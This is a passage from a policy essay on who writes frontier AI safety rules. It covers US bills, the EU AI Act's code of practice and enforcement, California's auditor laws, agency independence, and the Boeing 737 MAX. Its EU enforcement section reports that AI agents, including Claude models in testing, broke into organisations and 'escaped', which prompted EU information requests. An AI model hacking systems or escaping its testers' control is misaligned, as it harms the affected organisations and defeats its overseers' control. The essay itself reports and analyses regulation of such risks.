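Suppose a halt costs a developer $50 million a day, and officials think a model has a one in 20 chance each day of enabling a $10 billion attack. Each day spent waiting for a judge costs the public $500 million in expected damage, ten times the cost of the halt. If the true chance is one in 1,000, the expected damage is only $10 million a day, and the halt does more harm than good. The FRONTIER Act's approach is better if officials usually estimate the risk well, and Anthropic's is better if they often overreact or act for political reasons.

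Anthropic had a private reason to prefer a judge. In June 2026, US export controls forced it to withdraw two models for nearly three weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Its draft bill would stop any other federal agency from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause that covers even the president, but it applies only to actions based on imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could avoid it by citing a different reason.

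Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

### What a company's request for regulation shows

OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026 (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him.

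Trump was unconvinced. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that on 14 September he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He seems to have meant that people should distrust such requests, because no company would sincerely ask for its own ruin.

AI companies may never ask for rules that would ruin them, but the rules they do request could still be good for the public. Suppose extra safety testing would cost each of two developers $100 million. If both test, each avoids an expected loss of $150 million from an accident that would discredit the whole industry, and comes out $50 million ahead. A developer that tests alone avoids only half of that loss and also loses $200 million in sales to its faster rival, so it ends up $225 million worse off. Both developers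 would sincerely want a law requiring the tests, because neither would test without one.

A company might also ask for federal rules mainly to get rid of state ones, but Anthropic's record offers some evidence that this is not its motive. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company lobbied Congress in May 2025 against the moratorium, which would have freed it from state rules without imposing any federal duties, and that this angered White House officials. Amodei argued publicly that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state nor national rules. In June 2026 the company said that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law".

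Anthropic's later support for preemption is consistent with that position if its own bill counts as strong. But a company that writes the bill has an interest in setting a low standard for "strong". Anthropic may also have risked less than a rival would have by opposing the moratorium, because it already published a safety framework and had less to fear from state laws that required one.

Companies' reactions would be more informative if Congress kept the duties but dropped the preemption of stricter state laws. Companies that mainly want safety rules should still support the bill, while those that mainly want relief from state laws should lose interest. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA says that preemption "for its own sake" is not the industry's aim.

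CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Even if that assumption is right, the estimate is for preempting state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of the value of preempting a few frontier safety laws.

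### Obstacles other than capture

Industry influence can't fully explain why Congress has passed no frontier safety law, because Congress also refused to pass the preemption of state law that much of the industry wanted. Several ordinary obstacles hindered both.

One obstacle is that Congress divides AI legislation among committees. As a single bill, the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees. After the sponsors split it up, the Science Committee approved 11 bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, mainly Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Committee leaders also protect their jurisdiction. In November, some incoming Democratic chairs lobbied against a special AI panel that might have been able to handle the subject as a whole.

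When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so they will need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 House members. Democrats have won at least 259 House seats, so they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives.

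Time was also short. In September, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, but he said Congress shouldn't rush AI legislation. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Congress has often delayed other bills for similar reasons, though delay also gives lobbyists more time to work.

Members also genuinely disagree about what the law should do. Several wanted something other than audits and incident reports:

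- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep the ability to shut their systems down.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligent AI.
- John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz that would reportedly make companies legally responsible for reducing the harms their models cause.

A majority in Congress could favour some federal rule without any single bill having majority support. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, thought disclosure and outside audits could advance quickly because large developers and safety advocates both supported them. But agreement on those requirements does not settle the dispute over state law.

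### After the November elections

The elections of November 2026 weakened the industry's position in that argument. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preempt only state laws less protective than the federal one. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also expand incident reporting. Developers would face disclosure and audit duties if they let AI do most of the work of creating its successors (recursive self-improvement). Obernolte had not signed on by 1 December, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

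A court or agency would have to decide which state laws were "more protective", which wouldn't always be obvious. Illinois, for example, requires a yearly audit, as the FRONTIER Act does, but its definition of a critical incident usually requires somebody to have been hurt. If officials compared whole laws, they would have to weigh one provision against another. If they compared provision by provision, Illinois might keep only parts of its law, and developers would have to follow a mix of state and federal rules.

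The floor also makes it harder to get the bill past the filibuster and the president. Preemption of stricter state laws was the part of the bargain most likely to attract Republicans and the White House, and the revised bill drops it. Democrats could keep the floor and risk a veto, or accept some preemption in exchange for votes.

Democrats may get better terms by waiting. They won full control of six more state governments in November. If those states pass their own AI laws, developers will have more to gain from a national standard and should accept stricter federal duties to get one. In the opening example, if the expected cost of state laws rose from $60 million to $90 million, the developer would accept a federal replacement costing up to $90 million. But the public would have no federal protection while Democrats waited.

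In its final weeks, the outgoing Congress was closer to acting on chip exports than on frontier safety. Kasanmascheff (2026) reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that members of both parties wanted to use the annual defence bill to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. House leaders of both parties supported the idea, though it would reduce Nvidia's sales. Defence bills pass nearly every year, so a provision attached to one doesn't have to win a separate vote. Negotiators had not settled the final text by 1 December.

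## Delegated rulemaking: who writes the detail after the statute passes

A legislature that can't agree on the details of a safety rule can pass a law that sets a general duty and let another body write the details. The US Clean Air Act of 1970, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to decide what air pollution limits are needed to protect public health.

The political scientist Morris Fiorina argued in 1982 that delegation lets legislators take credit for a popular goal while an agency takes the blame for the burdens of meeting it. A senator who votes for "safe AI" can later tell an angry developer that the agency went too far, and even offer to complain to the agency on the developer's behalf.

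Delegation also makes it unclear who will lose. Suppose an agency has to choose one of three safety tests, each of which would cost a different developer $90 million and the others nothing. If the bill names a test, the developer that test affects will spend up to $90 million to defeat it. If the bill leaves the choice open and each test is equally likely, each developer expects to lose $30 million. The total expected loss is still $90 million, but each developer would rather let the other two pay for the fight against the bill, or save its money for persuading the agency to pick a test that costs another developer.

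Delegated rules can also be updated as the technology changes. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal regulated particular uses of AI and barely mentioned general-purpose models. The final Act lets the Commission adjust the computing threshold that triggers its strictest duties without a new statute.

### Writing the bargain into the procedures

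Lobbyists may shift their efforts to the agency that writes the detailed rules. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that legislators expect this and design the agency's procedures to protect the deal they made when they passed the statute.

Legislators can't count on correcting the agency afterwards. Suppose one chamber wants audits every 6 months, the other wants them every 24, and they settle on 12. If the agency then chooses 18, the second chamber will prefer that to the original deal and block any bill to restore the 12-month rule. So legislators decide in advance whom the agency must consult, what it has to prove and who can sue.

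A statute that gives an agency power over dangerous products can still favor industry through its burden of proof. An American drug company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, the EPA had to show that a chemical already on the market posed an unreasonable risk, which gave chemical companies an advantage in every later decision. In 1991, a court threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban because the agency had not justified it well enough.

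AI developers who help pass a statute could get the same kind of advantage. A clause requiring a regulator to prove a model is dangerous before halting it would protect developers for as long as the statute lasted, and few voters would notice it. Safety groups could likewise push for a clause requiring the developer to prove the model is safe.

Procedures don't always work as their designers intend. In a 1998 study of a new Medicare fee schedule, Steven Balla found little sign that the public comment process favoured the doctors Congress had meant to help. But Jason and Susan Webb Yackee found in 2006 that US agencies tended to change draft rules the way business commenters wanted, which suggests an open procedure can favour business even if nobody designed it to.

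### The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The EU legislated early and delegated much of the detail, so its AI Act is the best available case. Companies first argued over whether the Act should cover general-purpose models at all. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), published by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes a fierce campaign by large technology companies to keep them out. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

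By November 2023 the European Parliament wanted binding rules for the models themselves, while France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct with no penalties at first. Two of these governments had a national company to protect, as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had both lobbied against strict rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that large American technology companies also had privileged access to senior policymakers in the final talks on the AI Act.

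The negotiators settled in December. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

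The Act doesn't say which tests to run or how much risk is too much. That probably made agreement easier. Parliament got duties backed by fines, and the three governments got a code that companies would help to shape. The Act left the detail to several bodies:

| Text | Who writes it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | 13 experts appointed by the Commission | Voluntary; gives signatories an easier way to show compliance |
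| Technical standards, so far mainly for high-risk uses of AI | A committee of two private standards bodies | Voluntary; anyone who follows an approved standard is presumed to comply |
| Changes to the systemic-risk threshold | The Commission | Binding, unless Parliament or the national governments object |

#### Who shaped the Code of Practice

The 13 experts began work in September 2024 and took comments from about 1,000 participants, according to Euronews (2025). Providers had more access than the other participants. The Act says that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, may invite providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, whereas civil society and academics "may support the process". The Commission then held separate workshops for providers. There is a fair argument for giving providers more access, since they have to carry out whatever the Code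 requires, but the Act's wording also shows how a statute can favour some participants before drafting begins.

Companies used the access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object. Late in the process, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was again giving a few leading American companies privileged access. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that two campaign groups went to the EU's ombudsman, saying that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest.

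The Code got weaker in places as it was drafted. The second draft put large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks to consider. The final Code requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models, but excuses a company that has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one, or whose model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

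Meta's paper and the third draft are closer to proof of influence than anything available for California's SB 53, because the objection is on record and the change came soon after. They still aren't proof, because the experts had their own reason to move discrimination off the compulsory list. It usually arises when someone uses a model to choose job applicants or tenants, and other parts of the Act deal with those uses. The risks that matter most for frontier safety stayed on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

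A voluntary code also gives companies leverage they don't have over a statute, because the drafters want them to sign. The Commission offered signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). It could also threaten to impose common rules, which the Act allowed if the Code wasn't ready or good enough by August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta still has to comply with the Act and must show its compliance in some other way.

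#### Late standards and the Omnibus

The Act's other main set of duties covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn these duties into technical standards. The national standards institutes that make up these bodies send experts, many of whom work for companies that can afford to lend them. *Bias Baked In* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2025) found that just over half of the 143 members it counted on the AI committee came from companies or consultancies, and about 9% from civil society.

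The committee missed its April 2025 deadline. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including Mistral's, asked for a two-year pause on the duties for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The Commission publicly refused, but in November it proposed a delay for high-risk uses, citing the missing standards as a main reason. The resulting amendments, called the AI Omnibus, moved the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

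Campaigners say the wider package of digital reforms largely reflects lobbying by big technology companies, and that the Commission adopted the companies' arguments. In their public letter, the executives asked for a 24-month delay and got 16 months, which partly supports the campaigners' claim. But companies did need the standards to know what to do. There is no good evidence that company experts slowed the committee down on purpose, which would be more troubling. Even without bad faith, relying on a private committee gave the companies an argument for delay that they wouldn't have had if the statute had contained the detail.

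The executives won no concessions on general-purpose models, and the duties covering those models began in August 2025 as planned. The Omnibus even added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order changes and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). As a last resort, it can take a model off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, or 600 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

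The evaluation unit had only 36 staff as enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Brussels Times reports in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* that the unit can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, and that the Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives 24 August. Some covered safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published full summaries of their training data.

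The Hugging Face attack became an early test. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests, both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests for information (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

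Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests, and nobody had announced a fine. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts some research and the attacks happened during internal tests. The Commission could answer that the companies failed to assess the risks of that research properly.

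The EU's delegated rules have done more about the attack than California's SB 53 has. The pressure has now moved to enforcement, and some of it comes from the US government. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened a "very big price". A commissioner who wants to fine OpenAI therefore has to consider the risk of tariffs as well as the evidence. An open letter that Uuk describes points out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

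### California's private verifiers

California has tried delegating to private organisations. SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, set up a system of outside AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one.

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency must write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Starting in January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law to register with the same agency. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration.

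SB 813 originally offered developers much more. The table shows what a company would have gained from passing an assessment as the bill changed, based on committee analyses and the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

| Version | Who would oversee verifiers | Legal benefit for an assessed company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | A complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
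| May 2025 | Attorney General | Courts presume that the company took reasonable care, unless the person suing shows otherwise |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using criteria from a new seven-member commission | None specified |
| Signed, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | A court may treat the audit as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive |

The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Certifiers can therefore become an interest group themselves, since they gain from any law that makes their certificates valuable. The bill's first version protected the public poorly from this, because each certifier would have audited its own independence and the Attorney General couldn't have changed a certifier's plan. The committee also warned that immunity removes a reason to be careful.

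A certificate's legal value affects how honest the verifier is likely to be. Suppose a developer faces a $1 billion lawsuit that it has a 50% chance of losing. A certificate that gives full immunity is worth $500 million to it, while one that lowers the chance of losing to 45% is worth $50 million. The developer therefore has ten times as much reason to look for a lenient verifier when the certificate gives full immunity. Cutting the legal benefit made the system safer, but it also gave developers less reason to use it.

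By the end of August the bill had also lost its commission, and it contained no state-written safety standard. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the commission's seven members couldn't have the expertise to set standards for every industry, and that their standards might work as rules without going through the normal rulemaking process, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Senate passed an earlier version 31 to 7 and the final one 37 to 0, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). As with SB 53's audits, the only evidence of industry influence is that the objection came before the change.

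The result fails the first test of a binding rule because it places no duty on the developer, but it might lead to such a duty. Trade groups had opposed compulsory audits partly by arguing that the auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", and a registry with published criteria should make that argument harder to repeat.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Both California laws let the assessed company pay its assessor. SB 813 requires the fee to be a market rate that doesn't depend on the result. AB 1405 forbids auditors to have other financial ties to the company or to check their own work, but neither rule covers an auditor's hope of being hired again next year. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars individuals from seeking or accepting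 one only while they are working on the audit.

The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a randomised trial with 473 factories, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half the factories kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

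Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment and how much from the repeat measurements.

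Credit ratings provide similar evidence. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) studied bond ratings from the 1970s. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged bond issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors, and Moody's gave higher ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap closed. The problem was much larger by 2006. Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of mortgage securities that year and later downgraded 83% of them.

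After that crisis the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign agencies to rate complex securities, which is close to what the researchers did in Gujarat. The final Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first. The commission published its study in 2012 and never set up the board. Delegation can thus stop a reform without anyone in Congress having to vote against it.

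The problem should be worse in AI auditing because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas a Gujarat factory was one of many possible customers. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects a harsh report to cost it the next five years of work, or $10 million. If getting caught giving a false pass would cost $20 million, the auditor gains from giving one if the chance of getting caught is below 50%. Assigning auditors centrally removes most of the expected $10 million loss, since the developer no longer decides whether to rehire the auditor.

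Central payment would be fairly easy to copy. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, which the Assembly committee quotes, suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. Repeat measurements would be harder to copy. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading with a second probe, but a safety audit involves judgements about which dangers to test for and what the results mean. A second team could more easily catch an auditor who invented a result than one who was slightly too generous throughout.

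### What US courts let Congress hand over

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so courts limit how much of it Congress can delegate to agencies. The main test, which is easy to pass, is whether the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under this test only in 1935, and it has upheld laws that gave agencies little more guidance than to act in the public interest.

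Some conservative lawyers hoped to tighten the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned a fund, paid for by telecoms companies, that subsidises phone and internet service. Congress had set no maximum for the charge, and the Federal Communications Commission relied on a private non-profit company to estimate how much money the fund needed. The Court upheld the scheme by 6 to 3 because Congress had made clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, and the private company only advised. A federal AI law would therefore be harder to defend in court if a private verifier's verdict automatically stopped a release and no official could overrule it.

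The "major questions" doctrine is a bigger obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political importance, so the EPA couldn't use a general clause in the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity from coal to cleaner sources. An agency that tried to block frontier models under a general consumer safety law would probably lose for the same reason.

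*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects smaller questions. For 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. But the Court recognised that Congress can expressly let an agency define a term, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" to give the agency some discretion.

A statute on AI could be worded to meet all of these limits. The clauses below are illustrations.

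| Limit | Risky wording | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible principle | "The Secretary shall make AI safe." | "The Secretary shall set tests that reduce the risk of catastrophic harm, as defined in this Act, from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations." |
| Major questions | "The Secretary may take necessary measures." | "The Secretary may prohibit the release of a model that fails a required test." |
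| *Loper Bright* | The Act uses "frontier model" without defining it. | "The Secretary may define 'frontier model' by rule and shall update the definition as training methods change." |
| Private decision-makers | "A developer shall obey its verifier." | "The Secretary may accept, change or reject a verifier's findings." |

The FRONTIER Act in Congress handles the second limit well because it names the power to suspend a model. It handles the third less well because a judge would decide what "imminent" means without having to defer to the Secretary of Commerce. Adding a sentence that lets the Secretary define the word within stated bounds would help.

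The major questions doctrine also takes away some of the political benefit of delegating. Courts expect Congress to grant the power to block a release in plain words, so a legislator can't just vote for "safe AI" and leave that power for an agency to work out. Developers then know which sentence to lobby against. Congress can still let the agency set the tests, thresholds and reporting forms, which are the details that change fastest.

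State courts place similar limits on state agencies. In 2014, for example, New York's highest court struck down New York City's ban on large sugary drinks because the city's health board had made a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators. A developer could bring a similar challenge if the state office that writes rules under the RAISE Act tried to restore the ban on dangerous releases that the legislature removed.

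## Independent agencies and action by the executive

Handing AI safety rules to an agency helps only if the agency is harder for developers to influence than the legislature is. People who favour using an agency usually want it to be independent, but independence has at least six parts, and each blocks a different kind of influence.

| Feature | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
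| Fixed term | A new president installing a friendlier head straight away | Pressure from whoever decides on reappointment |
| Protection from removal | A president firing the head over a decision that a donor dislikes | Pressure from the legislature, and persuasion by the companies |
| Own funding | Legislators starving the agency by not voting it money | A new law that cuts the funding; bargaining by companies that pay fees |
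| Staff expertise | Reliance on a company's account of its own product | Companies withholding data or hiring the experts away |
| Limits on moving to industry | Officials going easy on a future employer | Jobs taken after the limit expires, or at the industry's law firms |
| Duty to act | A quiet decision to do nothing | Acting late, or doing the minimum |

A fixed term gives an agency head little independence if the president can end it early. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety regulator, has a five-year term but no protection from removal. Michael Whitaker resigned from the post in January 2025, about 15 months into his term, when the administration changed.

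Separate funding helps an agency keep its money when politicians disagree. Suppose two chambers and a president each independently have an even chance of supporting the agency. If the agency needs a new vote every year, it gets its money only when all three support it, a one in eight chance. If its funding is permanent, it loses the money only when all three oppose it, so it has a seven in eight chance of keeping it. The difference is smaller in practice because Congress often repeats the previous year's figure. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of relying on a yearly vote, but in 2025 Congress cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half.

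Limits on government testers moving to industry can make it harder to hire them, but without limits, testers may have a financial reason to avoid harsh reports. Suppose a tester could earn $600,000 a year more at a developer, and a harsh report would lower the chance of a job offer from 50% to 30%. The report would then cost the tester an expected $120,000 for each year in that job. A two-year ban on such moves would only delay the reward, while a lifetime ban might discourage the people the agency most needs from joining.

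A duty to act matters because an agency can favour a company most easily by doing nothing. An agency that "may" test new models can skip one without anybody noticing, but if it "shall" test each one within 60 days, outsiders can see when it misses the deadline.

### Removal protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Leaders of US federal agencies have now lost most of their protection from being fired by the president. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Supreme Court let Congress limit the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired Commissioner William Humphrey without giving any of these reasons, and after Humphrey died, his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court ruled for the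 executor, reasoning that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so its members exercised no executive power.

Humphrey was hostile to the FTC's regulation of business and had called the commission "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury". Removal protection can therefore keep an official who favours industry in office as easily as one who regulates it strictly.

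The Court refused to extend the exception in 2010 and 2020. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Court upheld the firing by 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them, so the president must be able to remove its members at will.

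A new federal AI regulator would need at least some of these powers, so the president could fire its leaders too. The FRONTIER Act would put its regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose leaders never had this protection. The Court did not decide whether the president can fire the Federal Reserve's leaders, and Mayer Brown (2026) notes that it also left open the protection of judges on specialist courts such as the Tax Court. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a separate ruling that day, which faulted the administration for not letting a Federal Reserve official argue her case. But the Court connects the Federal Reserve's possible exemption to the national banks of the early republic, and an AI regulator has no such history.

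Congress may still be able to protect the members of a body that only investigates and reports from being fired by the president. Such a body could test frontier models and publish the results, but only officials whom the president can fire could act on them. It might also struggle to make a developer cooperate, because the Court treats the power to sue as executive. The ruling concerns only the federal president, so it does not stop states from protecting their own regulators.

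If Congress wrote removal protection into an AI law anyway, a court would probably strike down the protection but keep the agency, as the U.S. Supreme Court has done before. Legislators who thought they were giving broad powers to a neutral body would have given them to the president. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, asked whether Congress would have given existing agencies so much power if it had foreseen this. Legislators could add a clause cancelling an AI agency's powers if a court struck down its protection. But a developer could then escape the law by challenging the protection, and would probably win.

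The ruling might also affect the agency's technical staff. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's broad language could give the president more authority to remove ordinary federal workers, although other precedents protect them. Losing the staff's protection could matter more than losing the agency head's, because the staff are the ones who know whether a model failed a test.

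The majority doubted that agencies like the FTC had ever been independent of politics. It quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, which says that shielding an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over it. Protecting agency heads from removal could then backfire if developers had more influence in Congress than in the White House. But developers could instead have more influence over the executive, since governors made the largest cuts to the AI bills in California and New York.

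### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A company can influence an agency without getting anyone fired. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe in March 2017. Two of the new aircraft then crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings on both flights.

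US law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's employees to do some of the agency's checking. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91.

The employees who represented the FAA still worked for Boeing, and they didn't always pass on what the FAA needed to know. The committee's staff found several examples:

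- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed.
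- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speeds. Hours later it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed didn't learn about the change to MCAS until after the first crash.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had also overruled the agency's own experts in Boeing's favour, on a rudder cable in the 737 MAX and on lightning protection in another aircraft. The FAA sometimes punished Boeing, but the penalties were small relative to its profits. A 2015 settlement resolved 13 enforcement investigations for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing broke its terms. Boeing had earned more than $80 billion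 in gross profit over roughly the period of the violations.

The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, called this regulatory capture. The evidence of capture is stronger here than for any of the cuts to American AI laws. For example, Boeing asked to leave out a modern system for alerting the crew to faults, partly because of the expense, and the FAA granted an exception. Such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

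Still, delegation alone can't explain the failure. Aviation authorities around the world delegate, and US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. A committee appointed by the US transport secretary defended the delegation system in January 2020. The FAA had meant to delegate the review of familiar, low-risk designs and check new or critical ones itself, but it relied on Boeing to tell it how new and how critical MCAS was.

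Frontier AI is less suited to this kind of delegation because each new model may have abilities that even its developer doesn't expect. Protecting the FAA's head from removal wouldn't have helped the agency learn about the simulator test. It might have learned about the test if Boeing had been legally required to disclose the result, or if FAA engineers had done more of the testing themselves.

### Drug approval after 1962

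The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has kept more distance from the companies it regulates. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an application for thalidomide, a sedative, went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency. She kept asking for better evidence, which restarted the 60-day period each time, while the company contacted her or her superiors about 50 times. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects.

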